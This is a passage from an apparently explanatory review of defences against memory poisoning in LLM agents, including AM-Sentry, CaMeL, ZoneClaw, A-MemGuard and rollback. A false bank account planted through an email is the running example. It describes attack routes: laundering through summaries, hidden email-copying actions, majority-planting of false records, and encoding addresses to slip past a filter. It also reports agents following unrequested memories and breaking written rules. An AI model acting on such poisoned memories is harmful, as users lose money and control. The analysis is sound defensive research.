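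Torres and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about AM-Sentry. Such an attacker would probably concentrate on the checklist's first question, because the combined score is lenient. Consider a false claim from an unknown sender that a hotel chain gives the company a discount. It could score 0 for its source and 0 for verifiability but 1 for the other four items, including sensitivity and future use. Sensitivity and source form one average and the remaining four items another:

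$$0.6\times\frac{1+0}{2}+0.4\times\frac{1+1+0+1}{4}=0.6$$

The minimum is 0.4, so the claim passes. The outcome then depends almost entirely on whether the model flags a hotel discount as potentially harmful. The trust scores that Sunil and colleagues tried on medical records had a similar weakness, since poisoned records could score as highly as real ones.

### Keeping a memory's origin

A harness can preserve information about where text came from during compaction by keeping message roles or by checking the summary against what the user wrote. But in the bank example, the assistant's memory must also still record, a month later, that the account number came from an email.

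Information-flow control tracks data through a program and restricts what untrusted data can do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), applies this method to agents. One model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any outside text. A second model, which can't use tools, extracts details such as an account number from an email. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call. Text in an email therefore can't add a payment to the program. It can still supply an account number, but the policy can block payments to an account number found only in an email.

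This protection disappears if the agent saves the number as plain text and later loads it as its own trusted memory. To extend the design to stored data, the harness would have to save each entry's trust level with it and restore that level when it loads the entry. It would also need a rule for text that combines several sources. The usual rule in information-flow control gives the result the trust level $\ell$ of its least trusted input:

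$$\ell\big(f(x_1,\dots,x_n)\big)=\min_i \ell(x_i)$$

A summary of the user's instructions and one web page would then count as no more trustworthy than the web page. This is safe, but it could leave an agent unable to act on most of its memory, because long sessions nearly always include outside text. Labelling each statement separately would keep more of the memory usable, but the harness would have to know which source each statement came from, and many summaries lose that information.

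*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) tested an information-flow defence of the same general type as CaMeL, though not CaMeL itself, on eight models. The defence let through 84% of direct attacks because it assumed that memory was clean. It also let through 68% of "laundered" attacks, in which the false content first passes through a step that hides its origin, such as a summary. A defence that tracked what each memory was derived from still let through 47% of laundered attacks, because summaries and echoed text broke the tracking.

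Louck's own design, TMA-NM, bases a memory's authority on the channel through which it arrived, even if its wording later changes. It can also permit an action that two independent, authenticated parties endorse. No direct or laundered attack succeeded against it, and the agents carried out the same legitimate actions as they did without a defence.

The results are excellent, but Louck designed both the defence and the benchmark, and there were only two kinds of legitimate action. The defence also depends on the channel being controlled by its apparent owner. If an attacker took over the finance director's account, a false bank notice would carry the director's authority.

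### ZoneClaw and the authority to act

Another approach lets the agent remember almost anything but restricts which memories can guide its actions. *ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this to OpenClaw, which normally loads all its memory files with equal authority.

The first test measured the problem with a harmless memory that told the agent to add a short review of risks and assumptions to suitable documents. The agent did so in 14 of 30 office tasks, although the user hadn't asked for it. A contrary instruction from the user reduced this to 0, and a contrary policy in memory reduced it to 4. A user can therefore override an unwanted memory, but only if they anticipate it.

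ZoneClaw divides memory into three zones. The first holds fixed policies that no part of the agent can change. The second holds trusted memories, which can fill in details of a task, and the third holds untrusted claims from outside material. Four roles, each with its own context and tools, share the work:

- A planner divides up the user's request, using only policies and trusted memories.
- An observer reads outside material and writes claims to the untrusted zone, with their sources.
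- A gatekeeper compares each claim with the policies and trusted memories, and is the only role that can promote it.
- An executor carries out the task without seeing the untrusted zone.

In the bank example, the observer would record the new account number as a claim from an email. The gatekeeper would find a different account in trusted memory and should leave the claim where it is, so the executor would pay the old account.

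Ma and colleagues tested four attacks. Two added a hidden action to a later task. One of these copied outgoing emails to an outside address, and the other repeated chat messages in another channel. The remaining two attacks gave the agent a false source, either a fake documentation site or a fake seller. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its last column covers only the hidden-action attacks, because a successful false source automatically makes the agent's answer wrong.

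| Defence | How it works | Successful attacks (of 120) | User's task completed (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97 | 59 |
| MELON | Blocks actions that the context would prompt even without the user's request | 97 | 59 |
| Watcher | Reviews each write to memory | 82 | 56 |
| ClawGuard | Checks tool calls against rules drawn up for the task | 72 | 50 |
| PrivSep | Separates reading from acting | 60 | 52 |
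| ZoneClaw | Limits the authority of untrusted memories | 0 | 55 |

The researchers adapted the four rival defences to this test themselves, so the comparison may be unfair to the originals. The adapted version of MELON, for example, omits its published method for comparing actions.

Across four models, ZoneClaw reduced successful attacks from 372 of 480 to 6 of 480, and the agents completed the user's task in 458 trials. All six successful attacks used the fake documentation site against Qwen3.7-Plus, where the attack worked in 20% of trials. In 119 of the 120 Claude trials, the attacker's claim stayed in untrusted memory, so the protection didn't come from keeping the claim out of memory.

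When Ma and colleagues removed the gatekeeper and copied every claim into trusted memory, attacks succeeded in 34 of 60 trials. In another test, they kept the gatekeeper but hid the trusted memories from it. It promoted the attacker's claim in 46 of 60 trials, but only five of those attacks succeeded because the executor refused many of the harmful actions.

They also tested the defence against two attackers who knew its design. One added false evidence that the company had approved the change. The other split the malicious rule between two emails that looked harmless separately. Neither attack succeeded in any of its 15 trials. Without a defence, the same texts worked in 11 and 15 trials respectively. With only 15 trials each, the true success rates against the defence could still be as high as about 20%, and both tests used one scenario and one model.

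A false fact that contains no request might be harder to stop. In a separate test, the gatekeeper promoted every harmless fact in all 30 trials, including a travel code and a project name. These facts came from emails, and the description doesn't suggest that trusted memory already confirmed them. Ma and colleagues explain that the gatekeeper judges each claim by what it requests. If so, it might also promote a false travel code, but they didn't test one.

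On the email-copying attack with Qwen3.7-Plus, ZoneClaw used 7% more tokens than an undefended agent, cost 74% more and took 177 seconds instead of 78. On 30 ordinary office tasks with no attack, it scored 47.0% on average, compared with 50.6% without a defence. The difference could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a loss of up to about 11 percentage points. The prototype enforces its roles with separate contexts and checks in the harness, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who can edit the files directly.

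Written instructions alone are a much weaker limit. In one defence, Leong told the agent never to email an address that the user hadn't given in the current session. Seven of the nine open models broke this instruction in all 280 runs. Leong also tried a filter that left the rule stored in memory unchanged, but removed such addresses when the agent read the rule back. The attack rate fell from 100% to 0% on the three models with reliable results, in 40 runs each.

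Leong acknowledges that an attacker could get past that filter by encoding the address. The filter also makes memory less useful, because the assistant could no longer look up a colleague's saved address, so the user would have to type it again.

### Confirmation by the user

A harness can ask the user to confirm a new memory when the agent saves it, or an action when the agent is about to take it. For example, an attacker might send a genuine-looking email that gives a new account number for a supplier. If the harness asks "Save the supplier's new account number?", the user would probably agree, since the email looks genuine. If it instead asks "Pay £8,000 to an account first mentioned in an email on 3 June?" before the payment, the user has a reason to check, because the question includes the amount and the source of the account number.

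Confirmation reduced the harm from false memories in CrAIBench and, with GLM-5, in CarryoverBench. But neither benchmark tested real people's answers, so the results don't show how often someone would approve a malicious transaction.

A user's real answer can even help the attacker, as it did in Rehberger's attack on Gemini. The harness should therefore show the confirmation prompt outside the conversation, with the exact entry and its source. It could also limit these prompts to payments, new recipients and other actions that are hard to reverse, because people who see many requests tend to approve them without reading. Neither AM-Sentry nor ZoneClaw tests these recommendations.

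### Expiry dates

An expiry date limits how long a false memory can do harm, but it limits true memories in the same way. Suppose relevant questions arrive at random, on average once every 30 days. The chance that at least one arrives within $T$ days of a write is

$$1-e^{-T/30}$$

The chance that the system uses a hotel preference before deleting it is about 21% with a 7-day limit, 63% with a 30-day limit and 95% with a 90-day limit. A 7-day limit would therefore delete a hotel preference before its first use about 79% of the time, whether the preference is true or false.

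Expiry works better when it depends on the kind of entry or its origin. An agent could keep a record of a user's allergy indefinitely but drop a claim from a web page after a week unless the user confirms it. Some facts come with an end date. In MemSecBench, the agent saved the supplier's temporary payment procedure without its end date. A harness could store such dates in a separate field that the summariser can't omit.

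An expiry date also has to carry over to anything the agent derives from the entry. Otherwise, if entries expire after seven days and the agent uses a false account number on day 6, its saved record of the payment would keep that number for another seven days. Sunil and colleagues made trust scores fall with age, but their experiment didn't isolate the effect.

### Checking memories against one another

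A monitor that checks one session at a time may miss a memory poisoning attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the attack looks like a normal write in one session and a normal read in another. A defence therefore has to examine the memories themselves or compare sessions.

A-MemGuard, which Wei, Yang and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares memories when the agent retrieves them. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), the model reasons separately from each retrieved memory about what to do. The defence then measures how far each line of reasoning departs from the others and removes the memories behind the outliers. It also saves these failures as lessons the agent can consult before taking similar actions.

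Suppose the assistant retrieves five memories about paying the supplier. Four lead it to the old account and one to the attacker's, so A-MemGuard would remove the fifth. But if the supplier really had changed banks, the correct memory would be the outlier, and A-MemGuard would remove that instead. Because the check measures agreement, it is reliable only when most of the relevant memories are correct and current.

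An attacker who knows this can plant several matching entries. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks with few planted entries but fails against FARMA, which adds consistent false records until they form the majority of the store. The paper proposes a rival defence, so an independent test would be more convincing, but the weakness follows from A-MemGuard's design. Legitimate use can create the same problem, since agents that act on a false memory may store more records that agree with it.

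The check also needs at least two records to compare, so *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that uses an adapted version of A-MemGuard, skips it when there is only one. Torres and colleagues argue that the method doesn't suit memories of plain facts, because these don't produce comparable lines of reasoning.

*MEMSAD* (2026) looks for unusual entries before the agent stores them, which takes about two milliseconds per write. A-MemGuard adds processing to every query, and the amount grows with the number of memories retrieved. The two defences could be used together, but *MEMSAD* doesn't compare them because A-MemGuard's code wasn't public at the time.

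Looking for unusual entries helps only if the attacker's entries are unusual. *MemMorph* (2026) tested three filters against its own attack, which plants fluent and plausible records of past work. The best filter, a language model that audited the memories, lowered the attack's success rate by 23.7 percentage points, but the attack still worked on more than half of the tasks.

The *MemPoison* benchmark, which is unrelated to the trigger attack of the same name, found larger gains from defences. Without a defence, poisoned memories changed 55% to 67% of responses, depending on the model. A filter for unusual memories lowered the rate to 43%, and one that cleaned suspicious content lowered it to 27%. The agents still answered 93% to 94% of ordinary questions correctly, so the filters did little damage to useful memory.

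### Deleting a false memory and what came from it

Suppose the company discovers the false account number in July and deletes the entry. By then, the assistant may have used it several times:

- On 3 June, it saved the number from the attacker's email.
- On 10 June, it paid an invoice and stored a record of the successful payment.
- On 12 June, it turned that record into a procedure for paying the supplier.
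- On 20 June, it scheduled a monthly payment that follows the procedure.

Deleting the first entry leaves the other three, and any of them can still lead the system to send money to the attacker. A summary carried forward in a long session may also contain the number. In *MemoryDojo*, such later entries accounted for a large share of the planted text that A-Mem retrieved.

Procedures can be especially hard to clean up if the agent revises them after use, as Hermes does. In the example, the assistant might add a step that checks the attacker's account for confirmation of payment. Removing only the account number would then leave a broken procedure, and the assistant might try to repair it using its other records.

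A rollback restores the whole memory to an earlier copy, in this case from before 3 June. This removes everything derived from the email, as long as the copy includes procedures and scheduled tasks as well as ordinary memories. But it also removes every legitimate memory from the following weeks. The company must also know when the attack happened, and it may not, because many poisoned entries look normal.

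A more selective method is to record which memories were in the context whenever the agent wrote a new one. The company could then start from the false entry and follow the links to everything that might depend on it. This helps if the agent searches for relevant entries, because only some sessions will have retrieved the false one. If the agent loads all saved memories every time, as Hermes does, every later write could depend on the false entry, and the selective method removes almost as much as a full rollback.

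The company also has to deal with problems outside the memory. The attacker's email may still be in the inbox, and an agent that rereads it could save the number again, much as some of Leong's agents recovered the attacker's instruction from the original document. Rolling back the memory also won't return money the assistant has already sent.

Dash and colleagues recommend recording each entry's origin and checking new entries against what the agent is allowed to store and do. Both would make cleanup easier, but the researchers didn't build or test either. ZoneClaw and AM-Sentry test whether a defence prevents the attacker's action, but don't measure how completely a poisoned memory can be repaired.
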